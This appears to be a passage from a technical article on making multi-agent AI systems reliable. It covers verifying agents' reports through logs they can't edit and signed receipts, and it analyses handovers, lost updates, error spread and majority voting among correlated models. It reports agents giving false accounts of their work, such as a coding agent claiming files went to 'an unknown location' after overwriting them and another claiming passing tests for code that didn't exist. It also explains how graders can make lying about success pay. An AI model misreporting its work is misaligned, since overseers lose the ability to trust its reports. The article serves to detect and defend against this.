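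According to the user's explanation, reported by Slashdot, the destination folder did not exist, so each move renamed the file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, leaving only the last one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that attempts to reverse the damage failed.

The agent eventually reported the loss, but its explanation was also unreliable. According to its message, which Gupta published in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". If Gupta's explanation is right, the agent had overwritten the files, so they no longer existed anywhere. Someone who believed the agent's version would have kept searching the disk.

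Listing the parent folder after the first command, before moving any files, would have shown that the new folder was missing. The client could also have blocked moves until that check confirmed that the folder existed.

### Reading the state instead of the report

The best evidence about an action is its effect. Before passing on an agent's report of success, code outside the agent can run the same postcondition check that a client needs before a retry. For a refund, the code would look up the account and confirm that it shows exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right customer. If the lookup is not yet conclusive, the code should report the refund as "unconfirmed".

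The software can also write the factual part of the message itself. If it takes the refund's amount and reference number from the account, the customer won't be told about a refund that the account doesn't show. The model can still explain the decision in its own words.

Checking the final state is easier in a benchmark than in a live system, because the benchmark's designers have already specified the correct state. In a live system, someone has to derive it from the request, which is manageable for refunds and bookings but harder for a request such as "sort out this customer's complaint". The check should also cover changes nobody requested, which a test that only confirms an expected refund would miss.

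An agent can break procedure and still reach the correct final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) audits what an agent did separately from what it told the customer about the rules. Advani reports that 27–78% of the benchmark successes examined in that paper involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. Finding these breaches requires a record of the agent's steps.

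### Logs the model cannot write

The client should record every call with its arguments, result and time, in a place the agent can't edit. An agent with command-line access can often change files on its own machine, so the log should be on another one. Test results should also come from the program that ran the tests. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that reported new code and passing tests, although none of the new files existed on disk.

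With such a log, the client can enforce a rule that an agent may not attribute a result to a tool unless the log contains a matching call. It can require the agent to give the call's identifier with each result, then compare the reported values with those in the log. This works best if the agent puts the values in separate fields. Gurram tested a monitor that blocked answers containing any number absent from the tool results. Only 24% of the answers it blocked for this reason were wrong, a lower share than among answers in general, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for reported values.

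The log should contain the arguments as the client sent them. In another of Gurram's tests, the software replaced one argument of the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. When the altered call ran without an error, the agents failed about two-thirds of the tasks they otherwise got right. Comparing the logged city with the user's request would have exposed the substitution.

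### Signed records for people outside the system

A customer or another company's agent usually can't read the client's log. The tool's server can give them evidence by signing a record of the call:

s = sign(K, [task, tool, arguments, result, time])

The model never sees the secret key K, so it can't produce a valid signature for a call that never happened. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Gurram cites a 2026 proposal by Basu that uses signed receipts to detect invented tool calls.

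The signed receipt has to include the task and the time, or an agent could attach a genuine receipt for yesterday's refund to today's report. The software that receives the report also has to compare the receipt with the agent's statement, because an agent could attach a valid receipt for 14 pumps to a claim of 41. Even a receipt that matches the statement shows only what the server returned, not that the refund reached the customer.

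### Making "I could not do it" an accepted answer

These checks catch false reports after the agent has written them. A builder can also give agents less reason to write them. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of success, takes away L points if it finds that the report is false, and gives h points for an honest admission of failure. If it catches a share c of false reports, a false report earns (1 − c) − cL on average. Honesty earns more when

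h > 1 − c(1 + L)

If admitting failure earns nothing and a false report carries no penalty, an agent scores higher on average by lying unless the grader catches every false report. Advani's best judge caught 13% of them when it flagged a tenth of the runs. At that rate, if an accepted report earns 1 point and a caught lie loses 1, an admission must earn more than 0.74 points to beat lying, which leaves little incentive to attempt a hard task. If a check of the real state catches 90%, honesty scores higher under the same penalty even when an admission earns nothing, so the grader can encourage honesty without rewarding agents for giving up.

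Many tests still give an agent no credit for honestly admitting that it could not do something, as with the agent in Iannillo and colleagues' study that reported it could not query its map tool.

A builder who doesn't train models can still change what the client accepts. The output format should allow "done", "not done" and "unknown", and include a field for what the agent tried. The client should send a "not done" answer to a person or a different procedure. If it instead repeats the request until it receives "done", the agent can end the loop by falsely reporting success.

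## Passing work from one agent to another

An agent's report can be true, match the log, and still mislead the agent that receives it. The receiver usually sees only the report, not the work behind it.

### What a handover leaves out

Suppose the inventory agent reads forty stock records to find out how many pumps are left. The latest scan of one shelf is three weeks old, and a delivery note for another shelf doesn't match the database. The agent picks the most likely total and writes, "There are 14 pumps in stock." The ordering agent can't tell this estimate from a count someone made this morning, so it treats the number as a fact and places its order.

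*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) names the problem that arises when one agent makes a decision under uncertainty and passes on the result without the uncertainty. The paper argues that another confidence score won't solve this, and proposes attaching a signal from the model's internal state. Most builders use models through a company's API and can't read that state, so they have to express the uncertainty in words or data fields.

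A single agent keeps its whole history in one input, while a team has to compress that history into messages, which loses information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss an unavoidable "coordination tax". Longer messages reduce it only up to a point. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that a message leaves out from information that the receiver gets but fails to use. In its synthetic tasks, models sometimes had trouble even with complete messages, and one compact message could work as well as an exchange of questions and answers. When a team fails, the builder should therefore first check whether the receiver's input contained the necessary fact, because if it did, a longer message won't help.

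### How often handovers and missing checks go wrong

The main attempt to count these failures is MAST, a taxonomy of fourteen failure modes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). It groups them into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents (for example, one agent ignoring another's input), and missing or faulty verification. The accompanying dataset contains 1,642 labelled runs from seven frameworks. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) reports that 58.1% of the runs have a design fault, 53.3% have a misalignment between agents, and 55.2% have a verification fault.

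These shares add up to more than 100% because a run can have several faults. Handovers and checks each went wrong in about half of the runs, but the labels don't show whether those faults caused the runs to fail, so it's unclear how many runs better messages would have saved. The models are also much older than the best ones of late 2026.

Rong He used 1,012 of these runs to estimate how often a single brief from one agent to another goes off target. The model is

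P(misalignment) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)ʰ

where h is the number of handovers in the run, q is the chance that any one brief goes wrong, and α is the framework's own background rate. The estimate of q is 6.1%, or about one brief in sixteen. At that rate, ten briefs in a row would all go right only 53% of the time. The estimate relies almost entirely on one framework, because the number of handovers hardly varies in most of the others. It is probably also too high, since a run that is going badly tends to loop and so records more handovers.

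### Stale views and lost updates

Agents that share files can also interfere with each other without exchanging any messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code agents working on the same app in separate copies of its code. Both needed to change the structure of the database, which the project does through numbered files called migrations. One agent created migration 267, and the other created its own migration 267 with a different structure, silently overwriting the first.

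Database engineers call this a lost update. Each agent acted on a view of the project that had gone out of date by the time it wrote. Three standard remedies would have prevented the overwrite.

| Remedy | What happens to migration 267 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Version check | The software accepts a new migration only if the latest one is still the one the agent saw. The second agent gets an error and has to look again | Agents may have to redo work |
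| Lock | An agent reserves the number before it starts, and the other takes 268 | If an agent crashes, its lock has to expire. If it was only slow, it may write after the lock has expired |
| One writer | Both agents submit their changes to one program, which numbers and applies them | All changes wait for one program |

A version check is usually the best default. An agent may work for an hour before it writes, which is a long time to hold a lock, and a model can use an error that explains what changed. The check should cover the files the agent relied on as well as those it changes. Otherwise the two migrations could be accepted as 267 and 268 even if the first renames a column that the second uses.

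These remedies protect updates but don't preserve the reasons for them. Meiklejohn also saw an agent "fix" a bug by reversing a change that another agent had made on purpose. An agent could make this mistake even if it had the latest version of the file and passed every version check, because it could still lack the reason for the earlier change. Agents therefore have to pass on the reason along with the change.

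Distributed databases can also use CRDTs, data structures that merge separate updates into the same result regardless of the order in which they arrive. A CRDT could keep both migrations, but it couldn't determine which structure the app needs. Meiklejohn, who worked on CRDTs for years, is unsure how much of this research will carry over to agents.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a task passes through fifty steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time. The chance that all fifty go right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then corrects them, only one step in a thousand leaves an error behind. The chance of a clean run rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. For n steps with error rate e and checks that catch a share c of the errors, the chance is

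P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

To reach 99% over fifty steps, the checks would have to catch about 98 errors in 100.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any remaining error ruins the result, that every correction works, and that the checks never reject good work. Real errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step, the average rate is still 1%, but about 68% of unchecked runs succeed instead of 60%. Some errors are also harmless, and later agents notice some of the others.

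If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, nearly two-thirds of fifty-step runs will have at least one false alarm. The system therefore has to recheck a rejected step, because stopping the task each time would do more harm than the original errors.

The most dangerous failures are those that every check misses for the same reason. If the first agent misreads the request in 5% of tasks, and every later check compares the work only with that agent's brief, the success rate can't exceed 95%, however many checks there are. At least one check near the end should compare the work with the user's original request.

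### Errors within a run and errors in the result

Kim and colleagues measured how a team's structure affects its errors. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which gave 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). They kept the tools, prompts and total token budget the same (tokens are the units of text a model processes).

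The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Error amplification within runs | Tasks solved | Final error rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, with their answers joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator, plus messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
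| Coordinator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 measures "trace-level" amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. They estimate it from the tokens in the record of each run. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails 53.4% of the tasks. They measure the change in the final error rate separately and put it at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The pooled success rates give a factor of 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for every other team.

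The trace-level figure deserves caution for two more reasons. It did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measures. They also report no coordination failures among independent agents, which never communicate, so it is hard to say what the 17.2 consists of.

The independent teams were also an unusually weak design. The software joined the agents' answers together without comparing them, so every agent's mistakes went into the final output. A coordinator at least reads each answer first. Teams with a coordinator also overlooked things the work had already established less often than a single agent did, even though handovers might be expected to cause this error. The rate was 8.3% with a coordinator and 15.8–25.2% for a single agent.

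Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns, while a team divided the same steps among three agents and used its budget for messages.

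Teams can do much better when they have a larger budget and a clear score. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared findings through a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k agents solved about as many tasks as 4k agents working separately. The advantage could disappear when compute was short or progress was hard to measure. A clear score probably helps because an agent can test a teammate's idea before building on it.

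### Predicting whether an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of epidemics to a single false claim. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads, β is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one neighbour.

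While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ(A) > δ

The matrix A records which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.25, the claim spreads in the first team, where βρ(A) = 0.4 is greater than δ, and dies out in the second, where βρ(A) = 0.2 is less than δ.

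To test the model, the researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

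The model's curves closely matched the measured spread, but the researchers had fitted β and δ to the same measurements. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim, and nearly any team with feedback would be above the threshold. These low values may reflect the experiment as much as the agents, because the error was in the instructions, which models are supposed to follow.

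The threshold can also miss errors that spread. In a strictly one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition never holds, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, try to predict spread from measurements of each agent. Their method, REPA, runs the same task twice, once as normal and once with an added error. Another model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, on four kinds of error, such as wrong facts and irrelevance. From these scores REPA estimates two matrices for each agent v:

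x_in = Aᵥf and x_out = Mᵥx_in

The vector f contains the added error and any changes in the messages from earlier agents. Aᵥ describes how these change the agent's input, and Mᵥ describes how the agent's output changes in response. If an agent tends to correct errors, the values in Mᵥ are small. Applying the matrices in the order the agents run predicts the change in the final output from the original error alone.

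Yu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions with three Qwen models and six kinds of team. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83–0.85, compared with 0.36–0.58 for the best simpler method. The average size of the prediction error improved much less, from 0.25–0.26 to 0.22–0.24. REPA is therefore good at ranking which setups are most sensitive to errors, but less good at predicting the size of the effect. It predicts changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent.

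In the same experiments, single errors appear less harmful than they do in Xie and colleagues' work. A factual error in one agent's input lowered the team's accuracy by only about 2–4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the input all the agents shared lowered it by 16–27 points. If a builder can run only a few checks, one of them should be on the shared input.

### What another tier of agents costs

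Large tasks often use a tree, in which workers report to managers and managers report to a root agent that writes the answer. Rong He estimates how many of the workers' findings reach that answer:

Y = Cᵏμᵏ⁻¹N⁰·⁶⁶

N is the number of findings, k is the number of tiers that summarise them, C is the chance that a lone finding survives one summary, and μ is the chance that a brief is on target. The exponent is below 1 because findings compete for attention. Adding tiers splits the findings into smaller groups, which reduces the competition in each summary, but each finding then faces competition more times. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so each additional tier multiplies the number of findings kept by Cμ. With the estimates C = 0.571 and μ = 0.939, two tiers keep about 54% of what a single agent would keep, and three keep about 29%.

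The estimate of C comes from 550 searches that each returned a single result, not from handovers between agents. It is the share of those searches in which the searching agent mentioned the result in its next turn. Some of the results it didn't mention were probably useless, so the agent was right to ignore them. The model's general form is more credible than its figure of nearly half lost per tier.

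Despite this loss, additional tiers have two advantages. First, they reduce spending on long inputs. In the model, two tiers start to outperform a single agent at about 400 findings when spending is equal. Second, the root agent reads fewer items, which matters because its input stays in context for the whole task. If 2% of items are wrong, a root that reads 100 findings directly has a 13% chance of avoiding every error. If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 82%, provided that only 2% of the summaries are wrong.

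That proviso is doubtful. The managers improve the root's chance only if they catch errors. If each summary covers ten findings and passes on any error among them, about 18% of the summaries will be wrong, and the root's chance falls back to 13%.

Depending on its settings, the model also predicts that 0.7–11.3% of 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex were large enough to justify delegating to a second tier. Agents actually delegated in 7.8% of the sessions. This is compatible with the model, but the predicted range is so wide that it is a weak test.

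### Designing the message

The inventory agent could have sent its count in a form like this:

```json
{
  "item": "pump",
  "count": 14,
  "basis": "estimate",
  "as_of": "2026-12-04T09:10Z",
  "sources": ["stock/881, version 17", "shelf-3 scan, 13 November"],
  "unresolved": "Delivery note 552 lists 4 more pumps than the database"
}
```

**Free text or typed fields.** With typed fields, the client can reject a message that lacks a date or gives a count as "a few". According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but currently stumble when they treat each other as long-lived peers. The designer of a form can't foresee everything, and might not have included a field for the discrepancy in the delivery note, so every form also needs room for free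 text.

A short summary with pointers to the original records keeps the important facts visible and lets the receiver read what the summary left out. Each pointer should include the record's version, since the record may change before the receiver opens it. Copying every source into the message is usually worse. In Rong He's data, when research agents had 200–400 links in their input, 22% of the links they opened were among the ten most recent, compared with about 4% if they had chosen at random. For any value that triggers an irreversible action, the client should fetch the original itself, because the model may not do so.

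**Sources and confidence.** *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes debate systems in which agents attach confidence values to their answers so that other agents can weight them. But a model's stated confidence may mean little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but the grounds for doubt are more useful than a percentage. An ordering agent that reads "The scan is three weeks old" knows what to check. The client can also restrict the `basis` field, allowing "measured" only when the log contains a recent tool result with the same value.

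Xie and colleagues built software that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and returns those that contradict them to the sender. Depending on the setting, it either verifies the rest or forwards them labeled as uncertain. In tests with planted false claims, some disguised as company policy or security warnings, the final result was free of the false claim in 32% of runs when agents reviewed their own messages. With the software, this rose to 89% on the setting that used the fewest tokens and 94% on the strictest, which used nearly three times as many tokens per usable result.

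The software also has to act on what it detects. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of the results were clean, about the same as with no protection. This version also used more tokens than the other partial versions the researchers tested.

Checks work best when a program can determine whether a result is correct. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so an agent could build on another's result without having to trust the agent that produced it.

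The agents also needed a shared view of the project. In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. This time they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, which used transactions to handle many agents writing at once.

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the right one to prove. Anthropic's staff reduced the risk of proving the wrong statements by giving the agents the 60 statements to prove and the definitions those statements used. A stock count has no equivalent of Lean. The closest substitute is to have the ordering agent's client query the stock tool again just before it buys, and ask a person to look at the shelf if the count still comes from a three-week-old scan.

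## Using several agents to check each other by vote

When no program can check an agent's answer, a builder can put the same question to several agents and use the majority answer. Engineers have long used voting to protect computers against faulty parts. Every honest agent must end up acting on the same answer, and researchers worked out around 1980 exactly when a protocol can guarantee that. The answer must also be right, but no protocol can guarantee this. It depends largely on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

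### Why two honest members can fail against one liar

Suppose the inventory agent sends the ordering agent a count of 41 pumps and sends the auditor a count of 14. When the ordering agent and the auditor compare the counts they received, the auditor reports 14. The ordering agent can't tell whether the inventory agent sent two different counts, or sent 41 to both and the auditor falsely reported 14.

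Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), show that no rule gets around this. In their version, a commanding general sends an order to some lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who can say anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. With three generals and one traitor, the argument runs as follows:

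1. A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so it has to attack again.
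3. By the same reasoning with the lieutenants swapped, Lieutenant 2 has to follow the order it received, and retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things.

The rigorous proof is in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Before it appeared, engineers generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

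Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them, and one traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated generals. The three could then cope with one traitor, which the argument above rules out.

Four members can cope with one traitor by adding a round of messages. The commander sends a value to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same result, using an agreed default if there is no majority. This takes nine messages. With seven members and two possible traitors, the same method takes 156 messages to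 agree on one member's value.

Signatures make the problem much easier, because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, see that the commander is the traitor, and both fall back on the default. A majority vote still needs more honest members than dishonest ones, so a group using signatures needs 2f + 1 members, the figure Pease and colleagues give.

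All of this also applies to agents, since the client software can sign and relay messages without involving the model. A company that runs all its own agents can do something even simpler and have each agent write its value once to a database the company trusts, where the others read it. The full protocols are mainly for agents from different organisations that have no record they all trust.

### Agreement on a false value

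The theorem guarantees only that honest members agree. If the inventory agent tells everybody that there are 41 pumps, every honest member will use 41, even though there are only 14 on the shelf. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about faulty input devices, and recommend using several separate devices for any important input, such as extra radars in a missile defence system.

They also point out that majority voting assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Agents don't meet this condition, since two working agents can read the same forty stock records and arrive at different totals. An agent that makes an honest mistake therefore counts as one of the f faulty ones, and the builder can't know f in advance because it may be zero on an easy question and seven out of nine on a hard one. For honest mistakes, it is more useful to calculate probabilities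 than to assume a fixed f.

### What a vote gains from independent errors

Suppose nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

This comes to about 98%. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right ever closer to 100% if every voter is better than chance and votes independently. If the voters are worse than chance, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right. When each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

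When errors are correlated, nine votes contain less information than nine independent ones, and a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. Let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose each Xᵢ has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The share of wrong votes is the mean of N such variables, and its variance is

Var = (1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

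The mean of n independent voters has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nine voters with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as only 9/5 = 1.8 independent votes. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/ρ = 2.

This number measures how much the vote share varies but doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In every row of the table below, each of the nine voters is right 80% of the time.

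| How the errors are related | Correlation | Effective votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 9 | 98% |
| On half the questions all nine vote alike, and on the rest they are independent | 0.5 | 1.8 | 89% |
| On two-thirds of the questions everyone is right, and on the rest each voter has a 40% chance | 0.5 | 1.8 | 76% |

The last two rows have the same correlation, but the vote improves on a single voter in one and does worse in the other. The last row may be closer to how language models behave, since hard questions tend to be hard for all of them.

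### How often models make the same mistake

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification without discussing it, then ran each program on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Some of the shared faults arose because programmers working separately misunderstood the geometry in the same way.

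Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of that gap must come from wrong options that are more tempting than others, which would also mislead people. But models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A builder who picks the best available models for a panel is therefore also picking models that tend to make the same mistakes.

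*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Across three datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voters would have achieved. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of this gap. The correct answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be differences of opinion.

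The correct answers are more certain in the legal benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the vote with the best single member in both studies.

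| Test | Members | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The average model in their test scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The vote fell short of the best model because the weak models had as many votes as the strong ones and tended to give the same wrong answers. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 98%. The comparison also slightly overstates the best model's advantage,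 because the researchers identified that model from the same questions.

A panel can outperform each of its members even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. By the same formula, they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new prompt for the same model helped less than adding a model from another family.

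### How much a better mix of models can gain

A vote can't produce an answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a ceiling. If β is the share of questions on which every member is wrong, no vote can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The same limit applies to a router, which is software that picks one model for each question. If the best member has accuracy a, the most that any such method can add is

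1 − β − a

Before building anything, a builder can measure how much using several models could improve on the best single one by giving all the candidates the same few hundred questions with known answers. In one of Chen's tests with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3% and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions, so the possible gain was 4.4 points. A trained router, which picks a model for each question, gained only half a point. When another language model did the routing, using a summary of each candidate's strengths, it sent every question to the same model.

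Chen also shows that β can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models, for much the same reason that the last two rows of the first table differ. In one test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 problems may be faulty. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, one had an inconsistent answer option and at least two depended on documents the models hadn't received.

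Since adding similar models helps so little, researchers have looked for models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how different two models are without any graded questions. It collects both models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and runs a compression program on them. Answers that compress much better together than separately share patterns. The measure then subtracts the effects of answer length and character mix. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of equally capable models, and slightly more right ones. A group with no majority gives no answer, so some of the avoided errors may have become missing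 answers.

Choosing models from different companies is a cruder way to get variety, and it may gain very little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest panel, in which two checkers judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

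p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A more accurate checker is usually a better choice than one from a different model family. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2%. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 were measured within and across model families, respectively, using small classifiers that read the models' internal activations. In the same data, pairing across families changed the rate of shared errors by at most about one percentage point, and with one type of classifier the rate rose slightly.

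### When agents have to reach agreement by talking

In the designs so far, ordinary software counts the votes, but in others the agents discuss a question until they agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether they can. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

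The group reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no saboteur. In most of the failed runs, the agents ran out of rounds. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Telling the larger model in its prompt that saboteurs might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

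The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Success fell further, again mostly because of stalls. The saboteurs rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number. They were also weaker than true Byzantine members, because each had to send the same message to everyone.

Both models are small and far behind the best of late 2026, which would probably do much better. But the task doesn't need a language model. With no saboteurs and reliable delivery, agents that all take the lowest number proposed will always agree after one round. The classical guarantees assume that each loyal member carries out its algorithm exactly, and a model prompted to cooperate isn't carrying out an algorithm. Each model should therefore only supply its answer, and the client code should run the protocol.

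### Six bad members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, seem to report the opposite. They connected seven agents in various networks, with up to six of them "malicious", and had them exchange answers to school mathematics problems and questions about safe behaviour. In a fully connected network with six "malicious" agents, the group got nine of the ten mathematics questions right, although the classical bound allows only two such agents among seven.

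This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about values that only the sender knows. A lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, but an agent given a mathematics problem can solve it alone and ignore six wrong answers, or recognise a correct solution when it sees one. If six agents report 41 pumps and one reports 14, an eighth agent that can't see the shelf has no similar way to check either count.

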